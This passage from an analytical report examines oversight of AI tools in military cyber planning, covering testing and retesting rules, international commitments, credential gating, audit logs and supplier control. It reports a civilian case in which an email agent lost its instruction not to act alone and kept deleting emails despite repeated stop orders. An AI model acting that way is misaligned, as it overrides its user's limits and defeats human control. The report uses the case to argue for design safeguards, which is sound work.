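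The instruction's standard table marks the collateral damage test as typically applying to attack capabilities and the tools that gain access, but oddly leaves the box for platforms blank. This makes sense if collateral damage is something code does when it runs, but much less sense for the mapping tool, which harmed the hospital by leaving it off a map. Testing organisations can modify the table for a particular system, so they could add the test.

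The instruction also excludes unmodified, publicly available software. A planner who pasted intelligence into a standard language model on a secure network might therefore be using a tool the instruction does not cover, even if the answer ended up in a target folder.

### International commitments

Governments have made several broad promises about military AI, none of them legally binding. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, states agreed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons, since accountability can't pass to machines. General Assembly resolution 79/239, from December 2024, affirms that international law applies at every stage of a military AI system's life. At the 2024 REAIM summit on responsible military AI, states that endorsed the Blueprint for Action also agreed that humans remain responsible and accountable.

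The principles that NATO allies adopted in 2021 cover system design in more detail, including traceability and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 calls for documentation that the relevant defence personnel can audit.

The coalition could honour all of these and still disclose nothing to the hospital. The UN and REAIM texts establish who should be accountable in principle. NATO's commitment to traceability would help an investigator more, but only if the investigator had permission to see the file.

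*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report by Blanchard and Bruun (2025) for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, compares autonomous weapons with the decision-support systems that staffs use for planning. An autonomous weapon can turn a false identification directly into an attack, while a decision-support system causes harm only if people act on its error. But decision support can affect several phases of the targeting cycle, starting long before anyone is ready to attack, whereas autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase. The legal concern with autonomous weapons is whether users can foresee and control the effects, while with decision support it is whether people rely on the software so heavily that they passively approve its output.

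Blanchard and Bruun see three options for governments: add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between decision support and autonomous weapons could justify any of the three, and recommend that states consider whether they need a separate process. The case for a separate process is fairly good for cyber planning, because talks about the moment of attack are unlikely to cover a mapping tool's settings. Blanchard and Bruun's SIPRI comparison also leaves out human rights law, which matters for cyber operations outside armed conflict.

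### Removing the means to act

A mapping tool that works on a copy of the intelligence database, with no connection to the operators' network and no passwords for their tools, can't disable a server, however wrong its output is. An agent that has those passwords can disable one at any time, even if it has been told to wait for approval. A briefing might describe both as "advisory", but only the mapping tool is prevented by its design from acting.

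Saito and colleagues describe a small civilian example from February 2026. A user told an OpenClaw agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act on its own. The agent lost that restriction when it compressed its record of the conversation to save space. It then kept deleting emails despite repeated commands to stop, until the user physically ended the process. Read-only access to the inbox would have prevented the deletions even after the agent lost the restriction.

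The inbox case shows that an agent can lose an instruction not to act on its own, and may then keep going after being ordered to stop. It is only one case, and military agents run under different controls, so it can't be used to estimate their failure rate.

The audit file should be kept on a system that neither the agent nor the planning staff can change, because a record is poor evidence if the agent can edit it or turn off logging.

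When an agent needs to act, engineers can still keep the passwords in a simple program outside it. The program can release them for one approved action at a time, after checking an approval that the agent cannot forge. The system itself would then keep a human in the loop. This would suit agents on the Army's own network better than those planned under ECHOTRIBBLE, which may have to work where no approval can reach them. Army Cyber Command's governance board could consider, for each task, what the agent would be able to do if it did not follow its instructions.

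NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor them and take corrective action. An agent with full access could meet that definition on paper if an officer were watching it. Removing a system's ability to act also does not prevent bad advice, since the tool that missed the hospital could never act on the server itself.

### Testing before use and after every update

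Before relying on the mapping tool, the command could test it on a practice network whose builders know every dependency. Even if the tool found all 60 hospital links in the test, its true miss rate could still be almost 5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. This estimate assumes that the practice hospitals resemble real ones.

Retesting would have caught the fault in the update only if the testers had checked which links each version found, as well as how many. Suppose the old version finds 92 of 100 known links and the new one finds 94. Despite its higher total, the new version may have gained eight busy links and lost six quiet ones, including the hospital's. Testers need to compare the two versions link by link and give more weight to losing a hospital's link than to gaining a warehouse's.

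The American instruction leaves the rules on retesting to each organisation's lead for cyber capabilities. Developers and testers must tell that lead about updates and about changes in the target's environment. This is sensible because a tool can become unreliable when the enemy's network changes, even if the software stays the same. They should also review the changes and recommend whether to retest. No fixed list of changes automatically triggers a new test, so someone could have classed the 50-query setting as a minor display change.

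Commanders can waive some tests in an emergency, but never all of them. The request form covers the operational urgency, the risk of going without the test and a legal review. A waiver can have no time limit, but the organisation must still complete the missed test later and report any unintended consequences each year. If the staff of the river crossing had used a waiver, investigators would at least have a document showing who accepted the risk, which they don't have when a test is skipped because nobody thought of it.

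### Suppliers and private cyber firms

Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure that no company can disable a system that American forces rely on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help with the hospital's problem, since a supplier could no longer change the map without the government knowing. But approval alone is a weak safeguard, because the procurement office might well have approved an update described as a clearer display.

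NSPM-11 also limits what suppliers can do about misuse. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though waivers of up to a year are available. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier AI was not reliable enough for such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Elected governments, rather than companies, should arguably decide how armed forces fight, but a supplier often knows a model's weaknesses best. The contract should at least require the supplier to report faults to the planners themselves, keep old versions for investigators and help reconstruct what happened.

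The memorandum's section on accountability concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and does not mention civilians abroad. The memorandum makes commanders answerable for obligations in those areas but creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

Private firms may also carry out operations themselves. In *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns*, Tucker (2026) reports that the White House has authorised cyber firms to strike foreign targets, and compares this to privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy vessels. If a firm acts on a state's instructions or under its control, international law generally treats the operation as the state's own. A loose licence to choose targets would make those instructions or that control harder to prove. The testing instruction binds organisations within the Department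 of War and does not name private firms, so a company using its own software might not have to meet the same standards.

The firm's employees might lose their legal protection from attack. Civilians lose it while they take a direct part in hostilities, which usually means causing harm in one causal step or forming an integral part of a specific operation. Saito and colleagues, writing about volunteer hackers, conclude that someone who approves each of an agent's steps meets this test, but someone who only gives an autonomous agent a broad goal and launches it does not. The test puts the second person in the same class as a weapons researcher, which they regard as contrary to the rule's purpose. If their reading also holds for company staff, an employee who supervised every step could be a lawful target, while a colleague who only launched an agent would keep a civilian's protection.
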